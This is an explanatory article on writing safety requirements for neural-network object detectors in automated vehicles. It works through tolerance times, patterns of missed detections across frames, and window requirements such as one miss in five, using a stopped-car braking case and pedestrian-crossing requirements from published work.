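# Safety requirements on learned perception over sequences of frames

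## Detectors that see one frame and systems that act over many

An automated vehicle or aircraft needs to keep track of which objects are near it, where they are and how they move. Its perception system is the software that does this. The central part of that system is usually an object detector, a neural network trained on labelled examples to mark the objects in a camera image or a lidar scan (lidar measures distances with laser pulses). A safety requirement on learned perception states which errors the detector may make, and how often, without making the vehicle unsafe.

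A detector processes each sensor reading separately, but the motion of the vehicle depends on many readings. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, work through the case of a car that approaches a stopped car at 40 km/h and brakes gently to a halt. The stop takes about five and a half seconds, so at ten readings a second the detector delivers some 55 outputs. One wrong output is unlikely to matter, but a long series of them may leave the car too little road to stop. Most evaluation of perception still goes frame by frame, which Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, consider inadequate for a perception system inside a vehicle.

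### From the sensor to the brakes

Autoware's *Architecture design* describes an open-source driving system that starts with sensing, followed by perception, planning, control and the vehicle interface. The lidar produces a point cloud, a set of points where its pulses struck a surface. The detector turns the cloud into a list of boxes, each with a position, orientation, size, class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and confidence score. According to Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, the default detector covers a square that extends 76.8 metres from the vehicle in each direction and keeps a box only if its score is at least 0.35. The stopped car is now one box in the list, with nothing linking it to a box in the previous list.

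The tracker links the detector's successive lists of objects. It gives each object an identity, estimates its speed, and can keep it for a while when the detector misses it. Autoware publishes the tracked objects ten times a second on a timer, whether or not every detector has delivered a result. A prediction stage then uses the lanes on a map to add each object's probable path.

The planner receives these predicted objects along with the map, the traffic signals and the vehicle's own position and speed. Autoware's *Planning* page describes the planner's output as a trajectory, a series of positions with a speed and an acceleration for each. In this example, the speeds fall to zero a few metres short of the stopped car. The controller turns the trajectory into a target steering angle, speed and acceleration. In Autoware's *Control component design*, an adapter then looks up the brake-pedal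 value that produces the desired deceleration in that particular vehicle.

A detector's error therefore affects braking or acceleration only if every later stage passes it on. The planner may also receive obstacle data that bypasses the detector. In Autoware, for example, it receives the raw obstacle points, which carry no shape or speed information, so a car missing from the detector's list of boxes can still appear as an obstacle.

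Some vehicles have no such chain. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a shift towards single networks that turn sensor data directly into steering and acceleration. Tesla's driving software made this change with version 12 in 2024. A requirement on detections cannot apply to a network in which nothing corresponds to a list of detections. But the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also uses "end-to-end" for systems that keep a learned internal structure and train it towards good driving, and the learned planner that Autoware now offers beside its rule-based one still takes tracked objects as input.

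### Counting a detector's errors

A frame is one sensor reading together with the perception output computed from it, and the frame rate is the number of frames per second. Checking the output requires the ground truth, which is the correct answer for that frame. In practice, the ground truth consists of boxes that people have drawn or checked. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019) introduced Waymo's public dataset, which has 1,150 labelled scenes of 20 seconds each. Each object keeps the same identifier from frame to frame, which is necessary for working out how long a particular car went undetected.

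The evaluator next has to match detections to real objects. A common measure is the overlap of the two boxes, or intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area common to both boxes ÷ area covered by at least one of them

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so it is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for separate ones. For three-dimensional boxes, the ratio uses volumes. According to *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023), a detection counts as correct if its IoU with a real object reaches a chosen threshold, commonly 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Suppose a stopped car is 4.5 metres long and the detector puts a box of the right size one metre too far along the road. Seen from above, the boxes share 3.5 metres of length and together cover 5.5, so the IoU is about 0.64. The detection is therefore correct at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75.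 Other benchmarks match boxes by the distance between their centres. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) gives two metres as an example of a limit, and the same box would be correct under that rule.

The overlap is also the same whether the box lies a metre too near or a metre too far, although only the second error makes the car brake late. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) criticises standard scores more generally for treating many kinds of error alike, whatever their effect on safety.

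Once the matching rule is fixed, the errors follow. A miss, or false negative, is a frame in which no detection matches an object that is present and matters. The last condition depends on the situation: Salay and colleagues point out that failing to detect a vehicle close by may be hazardous while the same failure far away is harmless. A false detection, or false positive, is a box that matches no real object, or a surplus box on an object that already has a match. Two ratios summarise the counts:

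Recall = correct detections ÷ (correct detections + misses)

Precision = correct detections ÷ (correct detections + false detections)

Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. Neither ratio uses correct rejections. *Improving Generalization Performance of YOLOv8 for Camera Trap Object Detection* (2024) notes that an image has no well-defined set of places where the detector correctly reported nothing.

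A lower confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, so benchmarks combine the two. Average precision is the precision averaged over different levels of recall, and mean average precision (mAP) averages this over object classes. Most published comparisons of detectors use mAP or a similar metric.

### Two detectors with the same recall

Suppose two detectors each process 20 frames of the stopped car, at ten frames a second, from a vehicle travelling at 40 km/h. Neither makes a false detection, and each misses the car in four frames.

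| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Frames missed | 5, 10, 15, 20 | 9, 10, 11, 12 |
| Recall | 16/20 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Precision | 100% | 100% |
| Longest run of misses | 1 frame | 4 frames |
| Longest time between two detections | 0.2 s | 0.5 s |
| Distance covered in that time at 40 km/h | 2.2 m | 5.6 m |

Detector B is the more dangerous for a braking car, but the grouping of the misses would hardly matter if the brakes released fully in every missed frame and gripped again immediately afterwards. The car would then lose 0.4 seconds of braking with either detector. With gentle braking of 2 m/s², cars using the two detectors would stop within 20 centimetres of each other.

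Vehicles have inertia, and their drivetrains respond with a delay that Autoware has to compensate for, so a change of command that lasts a tenth of a second has barely begun to take effect before the next frame cancels it. A tracker will normally carry the object across a single missing frame, in which case the command never changes. Four missing frames in a row leave time for the brakes to release and the car to gather speed, and the planner gets no new evidence of the obstacle until half a second after the last detection. Engineers in industrial process control observed in the 1990s that a controlled plant tolerates short bursts of wrong controller outputs. In the braking case of Salay and colleagues, even an interruption at the worst moment has to last 0.48 seconds before it makes a collision unavoidable. Detector B comes close to that limit if nothing downstream fills the gap in detections,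 while Detector A stays far from it.

Recall does not depend on the order of the misses, because it is one count divided by another and shuffling the frames changes neither count. There are 4,845 ways to place four misses among 20 frames. In 2,380 of them no two misses are adjacent, and in 17 all four are consecutive, but recall is 80% in every case. Precision is also unaffected by order, as is mAP, which treats each frame of a video as a separate image. *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection* (Mao, Yang and Dally, 2019) gives a starker example, in which a detector that finds an object only in the later half of its frames has the same mAP as one that finds it in every other frame.

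To measure the effect, they also suppressed the first five detections of every object in an existing detector's output. The mAP fell only from 0.64 to 0.63, while the average delay before an object's first detection rose from 9.0 to 13.8 frames. They then raised the confidence of detections that came 20 or more frames after an object had appeared, which lifted the mAP to 0.70 but left the delay almost unchanged at 8.9 frames. A team that selects detectors by mAP would strongly prefer the second change, although it barely shortens the delay.

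Metrics that take some account of time may not separate the two detectors either. Detection delay is zero for both, because both find the stopped car in frame 1. Hoss and colleagues describe a tracking score that counts the objects a system follows for more than 80% of their lifetime, and both detectors fall just short of that threshold. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stability index that compares the confidence and boxes for the same object in neighbouring frames. But misses affect seven of the 19 neighbouring pairs for Detector A and only five for Detector B, so an average over pairs could well rate Detector B as more stable, even though it is more dangerous.

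The index does show that a more accurate detector is not always more stable. Wang and colleagues tested 11 detectors on Waymo's data. For vehicles, TransFusion had the highest accuracy but a middling stability of 82.3 out of 100, while CenterPoint was more accurate than three of the others but had the lowest stability, 80.5. They conclude that the two measures show no evident correlation, but this seems too strong, since accuracy and stability for vehicles rise together across most of the 11 detectors.

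There is better evidence in favour of average scores. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) found a strong correlation between detection metrics and driving performance in simulation, although *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* warns that such metrics may be only weakly related to planning. A metric based on the planner's own errors reached correlations of 0.78 with the overall driving score and 0.77 with the number of collisions, and the mAP-based metrics did better still. The experiments used one planner and a fairly simple driving score. Even taken at face value, the result shows only that a detector with a higher mAP will probably lead to better driving than one with a lower mAP. It does not limit how long a particular detector may lose a particular car, which a safety requirement must do.

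### What a requirement can be about

A requirement can apply to the vehicle's behaviour, the tracker's output or the detector's output. Salay and colleagues quote a vehicle-level requirement of at most 89 crashes per million miles on average, with 95% confidence, from an earlier template for safety arguments. The same template contains a detector-level claim that a network correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them, but it contains no argument linking the two figures. Whether 87% is enough depends on which images the network gets wrong and how the rest of the vehicle responds to those errors.

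Requirements on the tracker concern objects that persist across frames. Hekmatnejad and colleagues state one in plain language: a newly detected object must receive a class within one second and then keep that class until it disappears. They have in mind the fatal crash of an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Several sensors had detected the pedestrian, so a count of missed detections would have shown few errors, but the perception system did not settle on one class for her and so could not predict her path.

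Only the vehicle-level requirement is about safety itself. Hoss and colleagues insist that safety is a property of the whole system and that a perception system can at best be reliable. The same detector may be acceptable in one vehicle and not in another. In the system Salay and colleagues studied, the tracker drops an object only after nine consecutive misses, so Detector B's run of four misses would never reach the planner.

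Engineers still want a requirement on the detector, because it is the part that they train, test and replace. In Autoware, changing one launch setting swaps the default lidar detector for another. Salay and colleagues observe that developers also retrain a detector whenever useful new examples turn up or the surroundings change. They cannot prove safety on the road again each time. Hoss and colleagues cite a proposed target of one safety-critical failure per billion hours, and demonstrating it by driving would take about a billion hours without such a failure, or more than 100,000 years for a single car. Engineers can instead run a new detector on recorded sensor data in the laboratory and check its output against the requirement.

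For that to work, the requirement has to describe what the vehicle can tolerate. The hazards in Salay and colleagues' safety argument are sequences of errors, but the detector processes single frames, and developers test it one frame at a time.

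## How long an error can last before it becomes dangerous

An error's tolerance time is the longest it can last in a given situation without making an accident unavoidable. It ends when the vehicle can no longer prevent the accident, which may be seconds before any impact.

### Tolerance time, reaction time and the interval in ISO 26262

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann et al., 2026) defines reaction time as the delay from sensor to actuator and sets it at 0.3 seconds. Processing latency is the perception software's share of that delay. Both are properties of the vehicle, whereas tolerance time also depends on the vehicle's speed and its distance from the obstacle.

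A constant reaction time does not always shorten the error a vehicle can tolerate. If the detector loses a car for half a second during braking, the brakes release 0.3 seconds after the first miss and reapply 0.3 seconds after the next detection, so they are off for half a second. When the detector finds a car for the first time, the whole delay reduces the tolerance, because the vehicle keeps approaching at full speed until the brakes respond.

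Automotive engineers already use a similar quantity, the fault-tolerant time interval. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines it. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) reports the definition as the minimum time from when a fault occurs in such a system to a possible hazardous event. The time to detect the fault plus the time to reach a safe state must be less than this interval, according to *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024).

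The interval therefore includes the time needed to avoid the hazardous event, which tolerance time leaves out. At the worst moment in the stopped-car case below, a car that never resumed braking would hit the stopped car after about 1.65 seconds, but braking has to resume within 0.48 seconds to prevent the collision. An engineer who treats the impact as the hazardous event would get an interval more than three times the tolerance time. Jones and colleagues note that deciding when the hazardous event begins currently relies on subjective judgement.

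The interval also starts with a fault, but a network can miss a car while all the hardware and software work as designed. The standard's guidelines, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), cover malfunctioning behaviour and exclude nominal performance. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) concludes that the standard's method is insufficient for hazards caused by performance limitations. The method assumes that faults occur independently of the driving situation, but a detector's weakness is likely to appear in the same situation that makes it dangerous. A newer standard, ISO 21448, addresses these limitations.

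### The stopped car, step by step

In Salay and colleagues' stopped-car case, the car approaches at 11.11 m/s (40 km/h), which is also its maximum speed. It brakes comfortably at 2.01 m/s² and can manage 2.86 m/s² in an emergency. A car that brakes from speed v at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. To come to rest four metres short of the stopped car, it has to start braking at a distance of

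11.11² / (2 × 2.01) + 4 = 34.7 metres.

Suppose something interrupts the braking: the planner treats the road as clear, and the car accelerates at its maximum of 3.02 m/s². Emergency braking can still prevent a collision, but only while the remaining distance is at least v²/(2 × 2.86).

If the interruption begins at distance x and speed v and lasts t seconds, the car reaches a speed of v + 3.02t and has x − vt − 1.51t² metres left. The tolerance time is the value of t that satisfies

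(v + 3.02t)² / (2 × 2.86) = x − vt − 1.51t².

Salay and colleagues obtained their worst case of 0.48 seconds by combining a physical analysis with simulation. The equation gives the same result for an interruption that begins when the car is 15.06 metres from the stopped car and moving at 6.67 m/s. During the interruption, the car speeds up to 8.12 m/s and covers 3.5 metres. That leaves 11.5 metres, the distance that emergency braking from 8.12 m/s requires.

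Salay and colleagues say this interruption starts 19.65 metres from the stopped car. They seem to have measured from the wrong end of the 34.7-metre approach, because a car that has covered 19.65 metres of it is 15.06 metres from the stopped car. This makes little difference, because an interruption that starts 19.65 metres from the stopped car becomes dangerous after 0.49 seconds.

Other assumptions matter more. If the car held its speed during the interruption, the shortest dangerous interruption would be 1.09 seconds. If it accelerated as before but its emergency braking were 8 m/s², the rate used in an example in *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), it would be 0.93 seconds. The tolerance time of 0.48 seconds therefore applies to a vehicle with rather weak brakes and a planner that speeds up as soon as the road looks clear.

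### From 0.48 seconds to 14 misses

At ten frames a second, 0.48 seconds is 4.8 frames. Four missed frames interrupt the braking for 0.4 seconds and five for 0.5, so the danger starts at five missed frames if the planner responds directly to the detector.

This vehicle, however, keeps braking during the nine misses that the tracker takes to drop an object. Five more misses interrupt the braking for long enough to be dangerous, so the detector can safely miss the stopped car up to 13 times in a row, but not 9 + 5 = 14.

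This sum depends on when the tracker deletes the object. If it does so while processing the ninth miss, the brakes release one frame earlier than calculated, and 13 misses in a row are already too many.

### Pairing a situation with a sequence of errors

Fourteen misses are dangerous only in certain situations. Salay and colleagues therefore define a hazardous misperception pattern as a driving situation in which some behaviour of the vehicle would lead to a crash, paired with the set of error sequences that would cause that behaviour. In the stopped-car case, the situation is an approach that starts at the comfortable braking distance, and the error sequences are those with at least 14 misses of the car ahead, not counting misses of a car in the next lane.

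The same idea applies to a car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. The danger is that it starts the turn when an oncoming car is too close. The detector could cause this by missing the oncoming car for several frames, or by repeatedly misjudging its position so that its estimated speed is wrong.

The 14 misses need not be consecutive. Two interruptions, each too short to be dangerous, may together use up the car's safety margin. Salay and colleagues found that this takes more than 14 misses in total, because the tracker has to lose the object again before the second interruption can begin. A rule that counts misses anywhere in the approach therefore also catches these cases.

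The threshold of 14 or more misses also includes harmless sequences. For example, two separate groups of nine misses add up to 18, but the tracker compensates for them. Salay and colleagues accept this overcount and treat every approach that meets the threshold as a crash when they calculate a bound on the probability of collision.

An undercount would be more serious. The claim that fewer than 14 misses are always safe assumes that a single detection restores braking at once. If the tracker instead needs two detections in a row before it reports a new object, 13 misses could be dangerous. After nine misses have made the tracker drop the stopped car, four more misses with one isolated detection among them would keep the brakes off for five frames.

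Slow recovery of this kind does cause collisions. In the highway-following tests of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The collisions happened after the vehicle reappeared, because the controller treated it as newly detected. Braking began an average of 0.6 seconds later than in normal runs.

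Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) reused the stopped-car case in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, applying the nine misses and the further five to a camera-based detector with a runtime monitor. But they based their safety calculation on the share of single frames with a miss and assumed that every missed stopped car leads to a crash, so the count of 14 has no effect on the result.

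### Moving the gap, raising the speed, seeing the car late

The equation also gives the tolerance time for interruptions that begin at other points in the approach. The car cannot exceed 11.11 m/s, which helps it in the first two rows.

| Distance to the stopped car when braking stops | Speed at that point | Longest tolerable interruption |
|---|---|---|
| 34.7 m | 11.11 m/s | 1.18 s |
| 30 m | 10.22 m/s | 0.77 s |
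| 25 m | 9.19 m/s | 0.50 s |
| 15.06 m | 6.67 m/s | 0.48 s |
| 8 m | 4.01 m/s | 0.53 s |
| 4 m | 0 m/s | 1.14 s |

The car can make up for an error by braking harder than planned, which saves the most distance at high speed, and by using the four metres it meant to leave free, which take longest to cover at low speed. Neither option gives it much extra time in the middle of the approach. The tolerance time hardly changes between 25 and 8 metres, so in this case a requirement based on the worst moment is not much stricter than necessary for most of the approach.

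A higher initial speed does not shorten the worst-case tolerance time if the car starts braking correspondingly earlier. A car that brakes comfortably from 60 km/h passes through the same speeds at the same distances as the slower car, including 6.67 m/s at 15.06 metres. But it has to start braking 73 metres away, close to the 76.8-metre range of Autoware's default lidar detector.

An error becomes dangerous sooner if the car is going faster at the same distance. At 15.06 metres, the tolerance time falls to 0.23 seconds if the car is doing 8 m/s instead of 6.67 m/s. Salay and colleagues likewise expect that fewer misses may be enough to create a danger in the left-turn case when the oncoming car is faster.

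A stopped car that the detector has not yet seen is a harder case, because the tracker has no track to continue and cannot absorb any misses. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, analyse a simple vehicle of this kind, which brakes fully once it detects an obstacle within a set distance. They call the road between that point and the last point from which full braking still works the buffer distance. The number of frames certain to fall within it is

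buffer distance × frame rate ÷ speed, rounded down.

In the stopped-car case, emergency braking from 11.11 m/s takes 21.6 metres. If detection should happen at 34.7 metres, that leaves a buffer of 13.1 metres, which is certain to contain 11 frames. A reaction time of 0.3 seconds uses 3.3 metres of the buffer and leaves eight frames. Eight misses at the start can therefore be enough for a collision, although the same vehicle tolerates 13 misses in a row once it is tracking the stopped car. The count of 14 depends on Salay and colleagues' assumption that the vehicle detects the stopped car in time to begin comfortable braking.

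Speed matters much more. At 50 km/h, emergency braking takes 33.7 metres, so a first detection at 34.7 metres leaves a buffer of about one metre, even if the reaction time is zero. The car covers 1.4 metres between frames, so the buffer may not contain even one frame.

### Seconds or frames

Changing the frame rate does not affect the 0.48-second tolerance for interrupted braking, but it does change the number of dangerous misses from 14. That number also depends on whether engineers adjust the tracker.

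| Frame rate | Misses before the tracker loses the car | Further misses needed | Dangerous total | Duration of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per second | 9 | 3 | 12 | 2.4 s |
| 10 per second | 9 | 5 | 14 | 1.4 s |
| 20 per second | 9 | 10 | 19 | 0.95 s |
| 20 per second | 18 | 10 | 28 | 1.4 s |

A limit of 13 misses, copied from the system that runs at ten frames a second, would be stricter than necessary at 20 frames a second and would allow a collision at five.

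Engineers should write the requirement in seconds, then convert it into frames for testing and recalculate the frame count whenever the detector, frame rate or tracker changes. A limit in seconds also covers frames that never arrive. If the sensor drops a frame, a count of missed detections may not increase, even though the car still travels a metre.

The labelled frames in the test data have to be close enough together to check the limit on how long an error can last. Kaul and colleagues evaluated detectors on two public datasets, one with labelled frames every 0.1 seconds and the other, nuScenes, with one every 0.5 seconds. The gap between labelled frames in nuScenes is already longer than 0.48 seconds, so its labels alone are not enough to tell whether a detector lost a car for 0.2 seconds or 0.6.

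### If every situation has its own tolerance time

Tolerance time arguably does not supply the number that a requirement needs, because it varies within a single approach and can be unlimited. *MTBF Model for AVs* notes that missing a vehicle ahead may have no consequences if that vehicle is faster than the automated one. In one recording that Kaul and colleagues analysed, a detector missed a vehicle in the same lane for about 16 seconds. The braking needed to avoid it never exceeded 2.4 m/s², which even the car in Salay and colleagues' case could manage. However, the detector was not controlling the recorded car, which slowed down anyway. A car that relied on the detector might have accelerated.

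Simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) support both the use of tolerance time and the objection. The researchers fed artificial errors to Apollo, an open-source driving system, as it followed another vehicle to a red light. They varied the share of time that Apollo detected the vehicle and the length of the gaps in detection. Increasing the share reduced collisions only until it reached about 75%, and the length of the gaps had a much greater effect. Even when the share was low, Apollo could avoid a collision if the gaps were short.

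The result was different when a pedestrian crossed the road. Perception reported the pedestrian in every frame, but the tracker often failed to recognise the same person from one frame to the next. As the probability of this failure approached one half, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake. A limit on the length of detection gaps would not have helped. A tolerance time applies to one kind of error, so loss of identity needs its own requirement.

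For gaps in detection, engineers can respond to the objection by basing the requirement on the worst case. The requirement is then a single number, which they can check without knowing the vehicle's speed or the distance to the object in each frame. However, they will reject some adequate detectors. A gap of one second at the very start of braking is harmless in the stopped-car case, but a detector with such gaps would fail a limit of 0.48 seconds. Engineers also have to restrict the worst case to stated operating conditions, because if a pedestrian may step out closer than the braking distance, the tolerance time is zero and no detector can meet the requirement.

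The alternative is to set a requirement for each situation, as in Salay and colleagues' patterns. This rejects fewer adequate detectors, but somebody has to list the situations, analyse each one and show that the list is nearly complete. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a US catalogue of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. That catalogue describes the crashes of human drivers, and automated vehicles may crash in other ways. Narrower situations also have less test data. For crowded scenes with a car ahead, Salay and colleagues found only 67 suitable frames in their dataset and could not restrict these to cars that had stopped.

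Jones and colleagues measure the fault-tolerant time interval in many driving situations and keep the shortest value for each hazard. Applied to perception, this method would give one limit for missing a stopped car and another for missing an oncoming car. The stopped car would need two limits, because the vehicle has a very different margin when it is already tracking the car than when it has yet to detect it.

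## The different requirements that "no persistent miss" can mean

In the stopped-car case, the detector can miss an already tracked car 13 times in a row without making a collision unavoidable. An engineer could turn this into a ban on 14 consecutive misses, a cap on the total misses in one approach, or a limit on how close together misses can be. Each requirement forbids persistent misses in some sense, but a detector could meet one and fail another.

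To compare these requirements, we can write a string with one letter per frame, using H for a hit, where the detector finds the object, and M for a miss. The string starts when the object becomes visible and relevant, and ends when it is no longer relevant. Each object has its own string, so three pedestrians in view give three strings.

### Six requirements on one object

- A run limit rules out k misses in a row.
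- A window requirement allows at most m misses in any n successive frames.
- A total limit allows at most T misses in one encounter, from the start of the string to its end.
- A detection deadline requires the first hit by frame d.
- A recovery rule requires q hits in a row within the r frames that follow any miss.
- A stability rule requires the object to keep the same class, the same identity or both.

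With q = 1, the recovery rule adds nothing to a run limit, because a hit within r frames of every miss means that r + 1 misses never occur in a row. The rule becomes a separate requirement when the tracker needs two or more successive detections to restore a dropped object.

The letters H and M cannot express whether a detector's label is stable. No limit on misses guarantees stability, because a perception system can detect a person without settling on one class for her, as the Tempe crash showed. Stability does not limit misses either, because a detector that finds the person once, with the right label, and never again has not changed its label.

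The table applies the other five requirements to strings of 20 frames, with limits chosen to bring out the differences.

| String | No 3 misses in a row | At most 2 misses in any 5 frames | At most 5 misses in total | First hit by frame 2 | 2 hits in a row within 4 frames of any miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHHHH HHMMM HHHHH HHHHH | fails | fails | meets | meets | meets |
| HHHHH MMHHM HHHHH HHHHH | meets | fails | meets | meets | meets |
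| HHMHH MHHMH HMHHM HHMHH | meets | meets | fails | meets | meets |
| MMHHH HHHHH HHHHH HHHHH | meets | meets | meets | fails | meets |
| HHHHH MHMHM HHHHH HHHHH | meets | fails | meets | meets | fails |

### Which requirements imply which

A window requirement of at most m misses in any n consecutive frames, with m smaller than n, also rules out m + 1 misses in a row, because such a run would fit inside one window. The reverse does not hold, since a ban on three misses in a row still allows four misses in five frames, as in MMHMM. In general, ruling out k misses in a row guarantees only that n consecutive frames contain at most n − ⌊n/k⌋ misses, where ⌊n/k⌋ is n/k rounded down.

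A limit of two misses in any five consecutive frames also implies the recovery rule in the table. After a miss, the next four frames can contain at most one more miss, so they include two consecutive hits wherever that miss falls.

The same ratio over a longer window is a weaker requirement. At most one miss in any five consecutive frames implies at most two in any ten, since ten frames are two windows of five. But the sequence HHHHMMHHHH meets the limit of two in ten and breaks the limit of one in five. A requirement of "no more than 20%" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the window length.

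A total limit of T also caps every window and every run at T misses. A window requirement caps the total only if the length of the encounter is bounded. Over the 55 frames of the stopped-car approach, allowing one miss in five permits at most 11 misses, which is below the dangerous total of 14, while allowing two in five permits 22. A detector that missed all 22 would exceed the total limit, even though it would never miss more than two frames in a row and the vehicle's tracker drops a car only after nine consecutive misses.

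A ban on k misses in a row also sets a detection deadline at frame k, but this may be too late. In the stopped-car case, a ban on 14 misses in a row would set the deadline at frame 14, even though eight misses at the start can be enough for a collision.

### The parallel with missed deadlines

Engineers who schedule computer tasks faced the same choice of requirements before anyone applied it to perception. Control software repeats a computation at a fixed period and should finish each repetition by a deadline. In 1995, Hamdaoui and Ramanathan proposed requiring a task to meet at least m of any k successive deadlines instead of every deadline. Bernat, Burns and Llamosí developed this into a theory of systems that may miss some deadlines, provided they do so in a known and predictable way, in *Weakly hard real-time systems* (2001).

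An average failure rate is too vague to rule out long runs of failures. *Stability Analysis for Nonlinear Weakly Hard Real-Time Control Systems* (Hertneck, Linsenmayer and Allgöwer, 2020) points out that a 10% failure rate might mean one failure in every ten attempts, or 100 failures in a row after 900 successes. Some real controllers tolerate isolated failures. *Global Scheduling of Weakly-Hard Real-Time Tasks using Job-Level Priority Classes* (2024) gives the example of CALLISTO, a reusable rocket developed by the French, German and Japanese space agencies. Its algorithms for estimating the rocket's state and controlling its flight lose almost no performance after an occasional missed deadline.

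*Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (Vreman, Pazzaglia and colleagues, 2021) lists four weakly hard constraints on any k successive jobs: at most m misses, at least h hits, at most m consecutive misses, and at least h consecutive hits. The first two are the same window requirement when h = k − m, and the third is a run limit. The consecutive-hits constraint resembles the recovery rule but is slightly stricter. The top string in the table meets the recovery rule but contains the five frames HMMMH, which have no two hits in a row.

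The notation varies between papers. Hamdaoui and Ramanathan use (1, 5) to mean at least one hit in five, which allows four misses. *SAW* (2020), which presents a tool for checking the safety of weakly hard systems, uses the same pair to mean at most one miss in five.

Perception engineers can reuse these definitions and the method for comparing them. One constraint is harder than another if every string that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, and Bernat and colleagues worked out exactly when this holds. A developer who has shown that a detector meets one window requirement can therefore work out which others it meets without testing it again.

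Vreman and colleagues stress that the effect of missed deadlines on a controlled system depends on more than their pattern. It also depends on whether the computer abandons a late job or lets it finish in the next period, and on whether the actuator holds its last command or drops to zero. Similarly, the effect of a missed detection in a vehicle depends on the tracker, so a window requirement that is safe with one tracker may be unsafe with another.

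Other parts of the theory do not carry over to perception. A scheduler can tell from a clock as soon as a job misses its deadline, and can give the task priority before it uses up its allowance of misses. When a detector misses a pedestrian, its output is the same as for an empty road. Identifying the miss requires a labelled recording or another sensor that did detect the pedestrian, so a vehicle on the road generally cannot count its own misses.

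Scheduling engineers can also use worst-case analysis to bound the number of missed deadlines in advance, because they know which tasks compete for the processor. Nobody has a comparable list of everything that makes a neural network miss a pedestrian.

Unlike a control task, which repeats indefinitely, an encounter with a pedestrian has a beginning and an end. None of the four constraints corresponds to a detection deadline or a limit on total misses.

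### One miss in five at a pedestrian crossing

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) sets requirements for a car that approaches a crossing at up to 60 km/h with a camera that takes 30 images a second. From 50 metres away, the detector has to identify every pedestrian on the crossing or within a metre of it. A more detailed requirement is that the detector should not miss an object in more than "1 in 5 frames" in a sequence of images from a video feed.

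This wording leaves open whether the limit applies to any five successive frames or to the sequence as a whole. Detector B from the earlier example, which misses four successive frames out of 20, would pass if the limit applies to the whole sequence but fail if it applies to every five-frame window. The requirement also uses "should", whereas the requirements around it use "shall", the usual word for a binding requirement.

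If the limit applies to every window, misses must be at least five frames apart. Few detectors could comply for long. Even one that missed only 1% of frames, independently, would break the rule about once for every 85 seconds that a pedestrian was in view.

Gauerhof and colleagues give two reasons for the requirement. Limited computing power may prevent the detector from finding every object in every frame, and the component that receives its output ignores changes that last a single frame. These reasons justify a ban on two misses in a row, but they do not explain why single misses must also be five frames apart.

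The number also doesn't come from the time the car needs to stop. Gauerhof and colleagues assume comfortable braking of 20 km/h per second and conclude that a car needs about 50 metres to stop from 60 km/h. But at that rate it stops in three seconds, after 25 metres. They seem to have multiplied the full initial speed by three seconds. The other 25 metres leave the car 1.5 seconds, or 45 frames, before it has to brake. By this calculation, a limit of one miss in five is far stricter than necessary at the start of the approach, although it may be reasonable later.

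They did not test the requirement, because they had no software that could follow a detector's results for one object through a video. Instead, they measured a log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over different rates of false detections. It was 29% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall. If a detector missed a pedestrian in 29% of frames, and the misses were independent, only about 55% of five-frame windows would contain at most one miss.

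### SMIRK's version and its arithmetic

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) adapts these requirements for SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. Its radar reports objects on a collision course, and a camera-based detector checks whether they are pedestrians. The adapted requirement covers "sequences of 5 consecutive images" at ten frames a second. In 99% of these sequences, the detector must not miss any pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one of the five frames.

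This is a window requirement, since 20% of five frames is one frame. It also tolerates some violations. But at ten frames a second, five frames last half a second instead of a sixth of a second, and each permitted miss lasts three times as long. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, the car travels 9.7 metres in one window. Borg and colleagues give no separate reason for keeping one in five at the lower frame rate.

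Another SMIRK requirement lets the detector miss up to 7% of frames with a pedestrian within 50 metres. If it misses each frame with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at most one miss in five is

(1 − p)⁵ + 5p(1 − p)⁴.

The first term is the probability of no misses, and the second is the probability of exactly one miss, which can occur in any of the five frames. For p = 0.07, they add up to 0.696 + 0.262 = 0.958. A detector that just met the 7% limit would therefore satisfy the window requirement in 95.8% of windows, short of the required 99%. To reach 99%, it could miss no more than about 3.3% of frames. If the errors are independent, the window requirement is more than twice as strict as the per-frame requirement.

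### Ninety-nine per cent of what?

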